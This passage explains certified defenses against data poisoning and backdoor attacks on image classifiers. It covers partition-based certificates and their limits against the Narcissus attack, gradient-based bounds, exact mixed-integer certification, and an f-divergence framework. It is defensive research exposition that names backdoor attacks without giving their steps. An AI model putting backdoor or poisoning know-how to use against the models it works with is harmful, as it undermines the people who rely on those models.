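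On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against nine added or deleted training images, or four altered ones. Narcissus alters 25, far more than this guarantee covers. For handwritten digits, the guarantee covered over 500 additions or deletions. The drawback is that each network learns from only a small part of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that good accuracy often depends on features found in only a few images, and many of the networks will never be trained on those images.

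A certificate also guarantees only that the poison didn't change the prediction, which may still be wrong. If a network trained on clean data would label any picture with a tennis ball "tennis ball", the certified prediction can be the same mistake. The defender also has to do the training, so the guarantee doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model.

Other methods keep a single network and its usual training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) calculates a range that contains every set of weights the attacker could cause, then uses it to bound the backdoor's success rate. The range also includes weights that no attack could produce, so the bound may be too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this by solving the problem exactly, so it certifies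 a model whenever the guarantee is true.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine training on random subsets with adding random noise to the images, labels and test inputs. Their guarantee can assume a limit on how much the attacker alters each training image, as well as on how many images the attacker alters. It can also cover changes to the test input, where a backdoor attacker adds the trigger.
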